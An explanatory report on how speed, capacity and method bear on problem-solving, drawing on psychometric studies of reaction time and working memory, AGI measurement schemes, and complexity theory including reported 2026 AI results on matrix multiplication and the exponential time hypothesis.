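# Speed and Capacity in Intelligence: Fast Shallow Minds, Slow Deep Minds, and Problems Beyond Any Fixed Mind

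## What speed and capacity mean

Speed and capacity are separate properties of anything that solves problems, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Speed is the rate at which it works through steps, and capacity is how much it can hold and use at once. Everyday words such as "smart" and "powerful" cover both. Researchers distinguish them in intelligence testing, neuroscience, artificial intelligence (AI) and the theory of computation, which studies how much time and memory are needed to solve problems. All four fields bear on the practical question of what a very fast but small mind or machine can and cannot do.

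A pocket calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers faster than a mathematician, but it cannot prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which the mathematician can do in a few lines. Similarly, suppose a chess beginner who learned the rules yesterday has a year to choose a move, and a master has one minute for the same position. Almost anyone would expect the master to choose the better move, even though the beginner has about half a million times as long.

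### The basic terms

In this report, *speed* means the number of elementary steps a system carries out per second. *Capacity* means how much the system can hold and use at once: its working memory, its stored knowledge and the number of its working parts, such as nerve cells or processors. In a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, the learned knowledge is stored in the *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts. *Method* is the procedure a system follows. *Reach* is the difficulty of the hardest problems a system can solve within a stated time. Deep minds have a longer reach than shallow ones. For many problems, a convenient measure of difficulty is *problem size*, written n, which is the length of the problem's description, such as the number of cities on a route or digits in a multiplication.

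A calculator is faster than a person at arithmetic but has less capacity and more limited methods, since its circuits hold only a few arithmetic procedures and a handful of numbers. Making it a million times faster would only produce the same answers sooner. Someone who calls a chess master "smarter" than a beginner might mean that the master has a larger store of familiar positions (capacity), has a better way of picking which moves to examine (method), or just finds the move in time (reach).

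The German reckoner Zacharias Dase (1824–1861) multiplied two eight-digit numbers in his head in 54 seconds, according to MacTutor's *Johann Martin Zacharias Dase*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' history-of-mathematics archive. Yet the mathematician Julius Petersen spent six weeks trying to teach him some of Euclid's propositions, without success. The trouble cannot have been a small memory in any simple sense, because Dase would stop a calculation at bedtime and resume it in the morning. Since he was fast and could hold many digits, the remaining explanations are that he lacked method or some kind of capacity that digits do not test. The evidence consists of nineteenth-century anecdotes, at least one of which may be garbled, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

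Dase took six minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers and 40 minutes to multiply two 40-digit numbers. For two 100-digit numbers, Futility Closet's *the best of times* (2005) gives 8 hours 45 minutes. If Dase worked digit by digit, as schools teach, the 100-digit problem required about 156 times as many small multiplications as the eight-digit one, but it took him almost 600 times as long. The extra time most likely came from having to keep so many partial results in his head, in which case his limited capacity was slowing him down. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated that a skilled mathematician with pencil and paper would need half Dase's time. Paper serves as extra memory, and on that estimate it helped more than Dase's quickness did.

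### The master's minute

Psychologists usually divide chess skill into recognition, which is fast and draws on stored knowledge of positions, and search, which is slower and involves working through possible moves and replies. A short time limit mostly reduces search. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, where the whole game lasts five minutes. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of about 0.9, although the players had less than 5 percent of the normal time.

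That finding is only about rank order, and everybody could play much worse at blitz and still finish in the same order. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) addresses the question more directly because it compares one top grandmaster's play under two conditions. When he played half a dozen grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead, he performed only slightly below his tournament rating.

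"Slightly" is debatable. The player was Garry Kasparov, then the world's best, and van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) point out in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that a drop of 100 rating points would have put him around tenth place. In their own data, from an online chess server and world championship matches, differences in skill predict results less well as players have less time. They conclude that slow search matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. A master with only a minute therefore does lose something, but the loss is small compared with the gap between a master and a beginner.

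A beginner who spends a year on a chess position will learn chess, and will no longer be a beginner when the time comes to move. To find out what time alone can do, we have to hold the mind constant. A *fixed agent* is a mind or machine whose speed, capacity and method do not grow.

### Thorndike's altitude, extent and speed

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike ran into the same difficulty when he tried to put intelligence testing on a stricter footing. Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1927), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, observed that the tests of their day mixed three quantities in unknown amounts. *Altitude*, or level, is how hard a task a person can do. *Extent*, or width, is how many tasks of equal difficulty the person can do. *Speed* is how quickly the person does them. (Thorndike timed whole tasks; he had no way to count steps per second.)

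The distinction between speed and capacity depends on defining "hard" without reference to speed. A defined group of people gets so much time for a task that more would not add a single success. The fewer who then succeed, the harder the task, provided that those who succeed are on the whole the abler ones. Allowing this much time keeps a task that is merely long from counting as hard. But the time must not be so long that the mind itself changes through growth or training, which rules out the beginner's year of study.

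Thorndike gave a principle for each quantity, always beginning with "other things being equal". One was that the harder the tasks a person can master, the greater the person's intelligence. He expected psychologists and sensible people generally to accept this. Another was that the more tasks of equal difficulty a person can master, the greater the intelligence. He expected less agreement here, because knowing more things is less clearly the same as being more intelligent. The third was that the more quickly a person produces the correct response, the greater the intelligence. He wrote that giving this principle much weight "arouses decided objections" among lay people and some psychologists, and that nobody would take it as an axiom. When he restated the principles as theorems, he weakened the claim about speed slightly further. He proposed calling a mind that does the same tasks in less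 time "quicker" instead of "better", to avoid assuming that speed and level can be traded off on a common scale.

Thorndike granted that the three go together. People who can do harder things tend to do easy things faster and to learn more of them. He accepted a mixed score for quick practical estimates, where some credit for speed might even increase the information a test yields per hour. For rigorous measurement, he wanted each quantity measured separately, with a known weight whenever anyone combined them.

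The book's later chapters support this for speed, but much less for extent. After correction for measurement error, altitude and extent correlated almost perfectly. Among 163 adults and schoolchildren, the correlation between speed on easy problems and altitude, the hardest level reached, averaged about 0.47 after the same correction. Speed therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in altitude, and Thorndike and colleagues judged the correlation too low for speed on easy tasks to serve as a measure of altitude.

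They also ranked altitude, the level of difficulty a mind can reach, above speed and the number of tasks a mind can do. If a job calls for 144 tasks of some kind and the best available mind can do 72 of them, other people can be hired to do the rest. If it calls for 20 tasks a minute and the best mind does ten, five ordinary people who do two a minute each can make up the difference. But if the job lies one level above the best available mind, hiring more people doesn't help, because altitude is "irreplaceable by anything save itself".

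The support for this large claim is mostly common sense. Thorndike remarked that nobody asks how quickly Milton could write doggerel. He did not test whether many lesser minds working together could achieve a higher level. Extra time cannot raise altitude under his definition, because difficulty is what remains once extra time has stopped helping. *Reach*, unlike altitude, is always given for a stated time, so a system that works faster or longer may well have a greater reach.

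Thorndike hypothesized that a higher intellect has more ordinary connections between ideas than a lower one, but no special process that the lower one lacks. That would make altitude a product of capacity. His hypothesis is an early version of a view that now seems natural to people who have watched neural networks improve with size.

Later psychologists kept speed separate from reasoning and memory. Kevin McGrew's list of sixteen broad human abilities, set out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has separate entries for processing speed, reaction speed and speed of movement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to AI. It scored models on ten abilities worth ten points each, where a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Reasoning rose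 from 0 to 7 and working memory from 2 to 4, while speed stayed at 3. Newer models have overtaken both, but the comparison is a clear example of capacity growing without speed. However, the speed score reflects time taken on simple tasks, many of them involving images, sound or a mouse pointer, and is a poor measure of steps per second.

Equal weights brought back Thorndike's ranking problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing new memories. Under equal weights, it scores the same as a system with 90 percent on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds objects that the two failures are not symmetric, because the system that cannot store new memories lacks something that is part of the concept of general intelligence.

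### Width, serial depth and growth

Thorndike's five hired helpers can double the output because the twenty tasks are separate, so nobody has to wait for anybody else. If the job had been a single chain of twenty steps, each starting from the result of the one before, the helpers would have been idle.

*Width* is the number of steps a system can carry out at once. *Serial depth* is the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate both with Sudoku, the puzzle of filling a grid with digits so that none repeats in any row, column or box. A stack of easy Sudokus is wide work because many blanks can be filled independently, so a roomful of people will finish the stack sooner than one person. A single hard Sudoku may take the same total effort, but each blank depends on others, so the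 steps form a long chain. The illustration works well but is a little too strong as a strict claim, because even on a hard Sudoku, helpers could each try a different guess for the same blank.

The strict version concerns problems whose size can grow without limit. An *inherently serial problem* is one that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, but no feasible number of extra processors can make its serial depth very small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such problems is widely believed but not proven.

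The last term is *growth rate*, which is how the number of steps rises as the problem gets longer. For some problems, doubling the length multiplies the work by a fixed amount, perhaps four or eight. Theorists call this *polynomial* growth, and long multiplication on paper is an example. For other problems, each item added to the description doubles the work, which is *exponential* growth. Looking ahead in chess behaves in much the same way. Every further move multiplies the lines of play to examine, so the beginner's year adds less foresight than its length suggests.

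Gauss described how factoring gets harder as numbers grow in a letter about Dase, who in 1849 had proposed to find the factors of every number from 7 million to 10 million. With small numbers, Gauss wrote, anyone used to reckoning sees the answer at once. With larger ones "this trouble grows in an increasing relation as the numbers grow", until a practised reckoner needs hours or days for one number, and beyond that the calculation is "entirely impractical". He recommended Dase for his quickness and perseverance. According to MacTutor, by his death Dase had finished the numbers from 7 to 8 million and nearly all of the next million. The work could have been divided, with a second reckoner starting on the ninth million at the same time.

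### Three questions

If speed can replace capacity, a small mind running fast enough can solve whatever a larger one solves in the same time. The familiar test case is a dog whose brain runs a thousand times faster than normal.

Doubling a fixed agent's speed gives it the same number of steps as doubling its time, so the question here is how far an agent with no deadline can make up for a small memory. For AI models, extra time means more *test-time computation*, the computing a trained model does while answering, as opposed to during its training.

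And is there, for every fixed agent, however fast and however large, some problem that defeats it?

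## Whether quick people solve harder problems

For more than a century, psychologists have tested whether people who do simple things quickly also solve harder problems. On average they do, but the correlation is modest, and it is hard to tell whether quickness itself helps.

### Speed tests and power tests

*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a *speed test* as one with items so easy that anyone could solve them with enough time. Scores differ because some people work faster. A *power test* has hard items and ample time, and many people would fail the last items even if they had all day. A pure power test measures Thorndike's altitude.

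The simplest speed tests measure reaction time. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen used a panel with a home key in the middle and lights around it, each with its own button. A person holds down the home key until a light comes on, then lets go and presses the button for that light. The time between the light coming on and letting go is the decision time, and the rest is hand movement. Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2023) point out in *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* that only the decision time correlates with intelligence in young adults. Each doubling of the number of lights adds about the same amount to the reaction time, a regularity psychologists call Hick's law.

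Most intelligence tests fall somewhere between pure speed tests and pure power tests. Part I of the Alice Heim 4, a British test, allows ten minutes for 65 questions. An able but slow person runs out of time and loses points, so some of the correlation between reaction time and scores on a test like this may arise simply because both measure speed.

### How large the correlations are

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlations between reaction time and general intelligence ranged from −0.22 when people responded to a single light to −0.40 when they chose among eight, according to Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*. They are negative because people with higher intelligence scores tended to have shorter reaction times. Squaring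 the correlations shows that the two measures share between 5 and 16 percent of their variation.

Der and Deary's own correlations are somewhat stronger. They tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69, on the Alice Heim questions. Scores correlated with simple reaction time at −0.27 to −0.32, and with reaction time for a choice among four buttons at −0.44 to −0.53. Part of that gap arises because people's simple reaction times are less repeatable from one occasion to the next. Studies that mix ages can exaggerate the link between speed and scores, because older people are both slower and lower-scoring. Pooling the three age groups raised the four-button correlation to −0.58.

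Time limits also exaggerate the correlation between speed and intelligence, though probably not by much. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023) describes two earlier studies that disagreed. In 1986 Vernon and Kantor gave half their sample timed intelligence tests and the other half untimed ones, and speed correlated slightly more strongly with the untimed scores. In 2002 Wilhelm and Schulze gave 367 people both kinds of test and found that speed correlated more strongly with the timed scores, though it still correlated with the untimed ones. The 2023 study looked at 200 young adults who had taken a timed reasoning test. It used the questions they left unanswered at the end of each part to estimate how much the time limit had lowered each person's score. With that effect removed, the correlation between reaction time and reasoning weakened from −0.42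 to −0.32.

The same study divided reaction time into a constant part and a part that grew with the number of lights. The constant part, which reflects seeing the light, pressing the key and being alert, had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07). The growing part correlated at −0.48. People who reasoned well were hardly quicker at reacting, but additional lights slowed them less. Other research also finds that speed on more complex tasks usually predicts intelligence better than speed on simple ones. This makes it hard to explain intelligence by basic speed, because the speed tasks that predict reasoning best already resemble reasoning.

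Working memory predicts reasoning much better than speed does. In 1990 Kyllonen and Christal tested four samples of US Air Force recruits on all three. Mashburn and colleagues report that working memory correlated with reasoning at 0.80 to 0.88, while speed correlated with it at 0.25 to 0.42. Working memory therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in reasoning, and speed for less than a fifth. These correlations are between underlying abilities, each estimated from several tests, so they are higher than correlations between single tests. But the comparison between speed and memory is fair, because it uses the same people and the same statistical methods.

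Time limits also affect the correlation between working memory and reasoning. The psychologist Adam Chuderski reported in 2013 that the two were almost statistically indistinguishable when the reasoning test had a strict time limit, and somewhat less closely related when people had ample time. With more time, people can forget something and work it out again instead of having to keep everything in mind at once.

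So capacity looks like the better predictor, although not every study supports this. Conway and colleagues found in 2002 that speed did not reliably predict reasoning once they took working memory into account. In 2019 Frischkorn and colleagues found that speed was moderately related to both working memory and intelligence, while their measures of attention control predicted very little.

### The theory that speed causes intelligence

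People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* describes Jensen's proposal that the speed of elementary operations, such as taking in a stimulus or retrieving something from memory, contributes to *g*.

In 1996, the psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave two reasons why quicker steps could let someone solve a harder problem, and not just the same problem sooner. The first is that slow people don't finish in time, which applies only when there is a deadline. The second is that the contents of working memory fade. Many steps need the results of earlier ones, and a quick thinker reaches the later step while the earlier result is still there. If this is right, speed would make up for limited capacity even without a deadline.

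Studies of ageing give the theory some support. Kail and Salthouse calculated in 1994 that adjusting for people's speed removed about 85 percent of the effect of age on matrix reasoning, which involves working out which figure completes a pattern. But Lazar Stankov found in 1988 that adjusting for measures of attention eliminated age differences in reasoning. Speed, attention and reasoning decline together in old age, so each can appear to explain the others.

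A person's slowest reaction times predict intelligence best, a pattern known as the worst performance rule. If basic speed were what mattered, the fastest times might be expected to predict it best. Lapses of attention would explain the pattern, because they produce occasional very slow responses. Mashburn and colleagues favour attention as the more fundamental cause, but they acknowledge that the rule doesn't settle the question. In simulations by Roger Ratcliff and colleagues, gathering evidence more slowly was enough alone to lengthen the tail of slow responses and produce the same pattern.

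### Speeding people up with nicotine

Speed and intelligence would also be correlated if something else about the brain made people both quick and good at reasoning. To find out whether speed is a cause, researchers have to change it and see whether intelligence changes too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), using nicotine absorbed through the skin. Their 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

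To check that the drug worked, the researchers used a memory-scanning task, in which a person memorises a short list and then judges whether a further item was on it. Nicotine shortened reaction times. It also brought forward the P3, a brain wave that follows a stimulus by roughly a third of a second or more. *Faster equals smarter?*, the conference version of the work by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, gives the effect sizes. Nicotine explained about 8 percent of the variation in reaction times (p = 0.026) and 12 percent of the variation in the timing of the P3 (p = 0.010). It explained 5 percent of the variation in intelligence scores, which was not significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.078). Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that structural features of the brain produce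 both.

The numbers don't quite support so firm a conclusion. The effect on intelligence scores was not much smaller than the effect on reaction times, which the researchers accepted as real. (The conference abstract does not give its direction, so it could have been a gain or a loss.)

The more serious problem is the small sample. With 47 people who each take the tests twice, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 0.4 of the standard deviation of the individual changes. The gain in reaction time was only about a third of a standard deviation on the same scale. If Jensen was entirely right, and a 0.4 correlation between speed and intelligence is wholly causal, the expected gain in intelligence would be four-tenths of the gain in speed, or about 0.14, assuming that both measures are equally repeatable. An experiment of this size would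 detect such a gain about one time in seven. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a little extra speed brings a large gain in intelligence, but it could easily have missed a small one.

*Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994) reports a contrary result. People scored higher on a hard matrix test in a session when they smoked than in one when they didn't. But the comparison cannot have been blind, because people know whether they are smoking, and any regular smokers may have been in withdrawal during the session without smoking.

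Nicotine may be a poor way to test whether greater speed raises intelligence. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a Danish experiment in which 24 non-smokers gave faster but worse answers after nicotine. If the drug makes people hastier as well as quicker, the two effects could cancel out in an intelligence score. Training can also raise speed, but so far it has not supported Jensen's case, because people who practise speed tasks get better at those tasks without improving on others.

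### Slower on the hard questions

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, studied how long 1,176 adults took on a power test, which had 24 matrix puzzles and no time limit. The data came from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study.

People with higher general intelligence were faster on two simple speed tests, as usual, but slower on the puzzles. A person's typical time for a correct answer had a correlation of 0.50 with general intelligence and 0.72 with the number of puzzles solved.

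Higher scorers could have taken longer because they reached harder puzzles, which take anyone longer. The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. To rule this out, Schirner and colleagues compared people on one puzzle at a time, counting only correct answers. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the remaining 16. Differences in how far people got cannot explain this reversal, because each comparison is between people answering the same puzzle.

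It does not rule out guessing. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so a weak solver who gets the twentieth one right may well have guessed, and guesses are quick. Some of the difference on the late puzzles may come from comparing people who worked out the answer with people who guessed it.

Even if guessing played no part, a person can take longer on a puzzle without thinking more slowly, because the time spent is the number of steps divided by the steps per second. The higher scorers were quicker on simple tasks, so they most likely took more steps on the hard puzzles, such as trying more rules or checking that the parts fitted together. Schirner and colleagues describe the puzzles in a similar way, saying that a solver has to break the problem into smaller ones and hold several partial answers in mind, and does better to put off the main decision until those answers are ready.

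To look for a mechanism, researchers built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, with connections based on that person's scans. The researchers adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition on every connection until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together as it did in the real brain at rest. They then attached a small decision circuit, in which two groups of simulated cells gather evidence for rival answers until one group reaches a threshold. When the activity feeding the circuit was more synchronised, decisions generally took longer and were more often right. With less synchrony, the circuit tended to decide before it had gathered enough evidence. More synchrony also made the circuit's working memory harder to disrupt.

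The models show how a brain could trade speed for accuracy without any change in its parts, but they are much weaker evidence that this is why people differ. In the real scans, average synchrony between regions had no detectable correlation with general intelligence (0.02). Its correlation with time per puzzle was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. The correlation was also 0.13 for synchrony inside the models.

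Some published correlations are far higher, including one of 0.77, but they compare group averages. Sorting 650 people into 20 groups and averaging each group removes most of the individual variation, which alone would raise a correlation of 0.13 to about 0.6. Schirner and colleagues also acknowledge that the models have thousands of adjustable parameters and that many other mechanisms might fit the data equally well.

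### Estimating speed and ability separately

Raw times and scores mix together a person's ability, a person's pace and the demands of the question. The Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden published a model in 2007 that separates them, using both the answers and the time spent on each question. One formula covers the answers. In a common version it is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates abler people from less able ones. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The other formula covers the time T:

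ln T = β − τ + ε

Here β measures how much time the question tends to take, τ is the person's speed, and ε is random variation. If β is 4 and T is in seconds, someone of average speed (τ = 0) typically takes about 55 seconds. Someone with a τ of 0.69 typically takes half as long as the average person on every question.

Ability (θ) appears only in the first formula and speed (τ) only in the second, so a person can be high on one and low on the other. The model also includes a correlation ρ between θ and τ across people, which shows whether quick people tend to solve harder problems on a particular test. Estimates of ρ have been positive on some tests and negative on others.

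The basic model assumes that each person works at one speed throughout the test, so abler people should be either quicker on every question or slower on every question. The reversal that Schirner and colleagues found after the eighth puzzle does not fit this assumption, and it suggests that abler people slow down more as the questions get harder. τ also depends on how many steps a person takes, so someone who checks every answer twice will have a low τ however fast the individual steps are.

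The *drift-diffusion model* treats a simple decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. A cautious person sets the boundary further away and answers later but more accurately. The *drift rate* is how fast the evidence builds up, and it is estimated separately from caution and from the time needed to see the question and press a key. Mashburn and colleagues cite a typical correlation of about 0.5 between drift rate and mental ability, which is better evidence for a link with speed than raw reaction times can give. But they add that the model doesn't explain why evidence builds up faster in some people. The cause could be quicker nerve cells or steadier attention.

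### Speed in two schemes for measuring AI

The same disagreement has carried over into attempts to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues counted speed as one of ten abilities, gave it a tenth of the total score, and split that tenth equally among ten skills. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three points for speed, all in reading, writing and arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, which is meant for harder problems.

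In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, attention and learning, but leave out speed. They accept that speed is partly mental, since a better strategy or a quicker connection to relevant knowledge saves time, but they think it does not fit well as a mental faculty because it also depends on the hardware and the network. They still want researchers to measure response speed on every kind of task, because a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is no use, and a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is worth more than one that needs six hours.

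Burnell and colleagues' arrangement is better for judging how hard a problem a system can solve. Psychologists can learn something about a person's reasoning from a speed test only because speed and reasoning ability are correlated in humans. They need not be correlated in machines, because an engineer can change the chips without changing the model. If GPT-5 needed only faster chips to pass the remaining speed tests, those chips would add seven points to its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme without helping it solve any harder problems.

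## Why much more speed solves only slightly larger problems

How much larger a problem a faster machine can solve depends on how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. If the work grows in proportion to the size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger. If every added item doubles the work, the same machine can handle only about ten more items.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

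Suppose that a method takes T(n) steps on a problem of size n, and that a machine using it can just finish size n before the deadline. A machine k times faster completes k times as many steps, so it reaches the size n′ at which

T(n′) = k · T(n)

If a machine can handle up to n items in a given time, a machine k times faster can handle a larger number, n′, in the same time. If the work grows as n², then n′² = k · n², so n′ is √k times n. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, then n′ = n + log₂ k. A speed-up therefore multiplies the manageable size under polynomial growth but adds only a fixed amount under exponential growth, whether the old machine could manage 20 items or 2,000.

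| Steps needed | Example | Reach of a machine 1,000 times faster | Reach of a machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading through a list | 1,000 × n | 1,000,000 × n |
| n² | Comparing every pair of items on a list | about 32 × n | 1,000 × n |
| n³ | Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method | 10 × n | 100 × n |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | about n + 10 | about n + 20 |

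The phrase "slightly larger" fits only the last row. A tenfold gain in size is much smaller than the thousandfold gain in speed needed to get it, but it is still large.

Suppose a safe has a row of switches and opens for only one combination of ups and downs. A machine that tests a billion combinations a second gets through 3.6 trillion in an hour. Forty-one switches have about 2.2 trillion combinations and 42 have about 4.4 trillion, so in an hour the machine is certain to open a safe with 41 switches but not one with 42. A machine a million times faster is certain to open one with 61 switches in the same time, so adding 20 switches to the safe cancels out the gain in speed.

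Patience follows the same arithmetic. If the original machine works for a million hours, or about 114 years, it also reaches 61.

### Better methods

Now suppose someone finds a method whose work grows as 1.1ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. A millionfold speed-up then adds about 145 to n instead of 20, but the new method achieves much more than the speed-up does. It lets the original slow machine reach n = 303 in an hour, about five times as far as the machine that is a million times faster but still tries every combination. To reach 303 in an hour by exhaustive search, a machine would have to be more than 10⁷⁸ times faster than the original.

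No such method exists for the safe, because a failed combination gives no hint about the right one. Most puzzles have more structure than that, but it is hard to know whether anyone has exploited all of it. For matrix multiplication, we now know the answer, at least for the growth rate.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in all, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers slowly lowered it further, to 2.371177 by August 2026, according to *When is it plausible that a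 result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the exponent to 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can go lower. Doubling the matrix's width therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best. A thousandfold speed-up allows a matrix about 21 times as wide, compared with 10 times for the schoolbook method.

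The lower bound surprised the experts more than the faster method did. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that anyone might prove an exponent of 2.25 optimal. The obvious lower bound on the exponent was 2, because the result has n² entries and a computer has to produce them all. The Russian-language article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the new bound as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions the method uses. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million multiplications or divisions. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications, so no method could reduce that number more than 2,000-fold.

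However, an exponent leaves out constant factors. If a method takes a million times n^(9/4) steps, it beats one that takes n³ steps only when the matrices have more than 100 million rows. Theorists use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods that win only at sizes nobody will ever meet. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) adds that memory access, parallel processing and hardware also affect practical speed. Progress at one small size can look quite different from progress on the exponent. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, notes that Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, and that in 2025 a Google DeepMind system reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

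### P, NP and a tour of Sweden

In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip that visits each of 24,978 places in Sweden once. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits. Researchers needed another 14 months, and the equivalent of 85 years of computing on one machine, to prove that no shorter trip exists, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

Finding the shortest such trip is the *travelling salesman problem*. Theorists usually turn it into the yes-or-no question of whether there is a round trip no longer than a given length. If someone supplies the trip, a computer can confirm a "yes" in a fraction of a second by adding up the distances. A "no" is harder to check, because adding up the distances in one trip doesn't show that every other trip is too long.

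*P* is the set of yes-or-no problems that some method always solves in a polynomial number of steps. *NP* is the set of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a polynomial number of steps. The travelling salesman question is in NP because the trip itself is such a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. The *P versus NP* question, which is still open, is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

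The travelling salesman question is also *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in NP. This is because a computer can translate any NP problem into a question about trips that is at most polynomially longer. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) gives the similar example of finding a path through a network that visits every point exactly once.

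If P equals NP, speed helps far more on these problems than the last row of the table suggests, because some method solves them in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ. Gasarch gives two main reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for a polynomial method for an NP-complete problem and failed, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy, which he finds hard to believe.

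The argument from failed attempts has become weaker. For decades theorists also believed that nobody could substantially beat n² steps for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that in October 2026 Virginia Williams and Josh Alman solved it in about n^1.9992 steps, using a crucial idea from a model made by the AI company Anthropic. This disproved the belief, although the improvement has no practical value. On a list of a million numbers, it saves about 1 percent of the steps if the constant factors are equal.

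A second belief fell the same month. *3-SAT* is an NP-complete problem about n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables, with a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has that value. The question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had lowered the base, but the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the growth would always be exponential with some base above 1. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the growth rate of OpenAI's method as roughly

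2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. This is slower than any exponential and faster than any polynomial. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds more variables to a large problem than to a small one, though the improvement is very gradual. Between a thousand variables and a trillion, the number of doublings per variable falls by only about a fifth (with logarithms to base 2).

A faster method for one NP-complete problem speeds up the others only once we translate them into that problem, and translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. The best methods for *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, take about 2^(n/2) steps, so a thousandfold speed-up adds only about 20 numbers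 to the largest problem we can solve in the same time.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation. By late November he had raised it to 96 (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Experts disagree much more about how close a proof is. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that after still more AI results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Fortnow wrote the same week that a proof remained "far out of reach for man or machine".

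One reason for Fortnow's caution is that nobody can prove much about unrestricted computation. The usual plan is to show that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many logic gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a far weaker result, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in OpenAI's matrix paper. The result shows that checking a list of n items for duplicates needs at least about n times a small power of log n gates. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems never exceeded a constant times n.

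### The permanent and the determinant

Theorists have had more success with computers that can only add and multiply. In a 2-by-2 matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent is the sum of all possible products of one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For the 3-by-3 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

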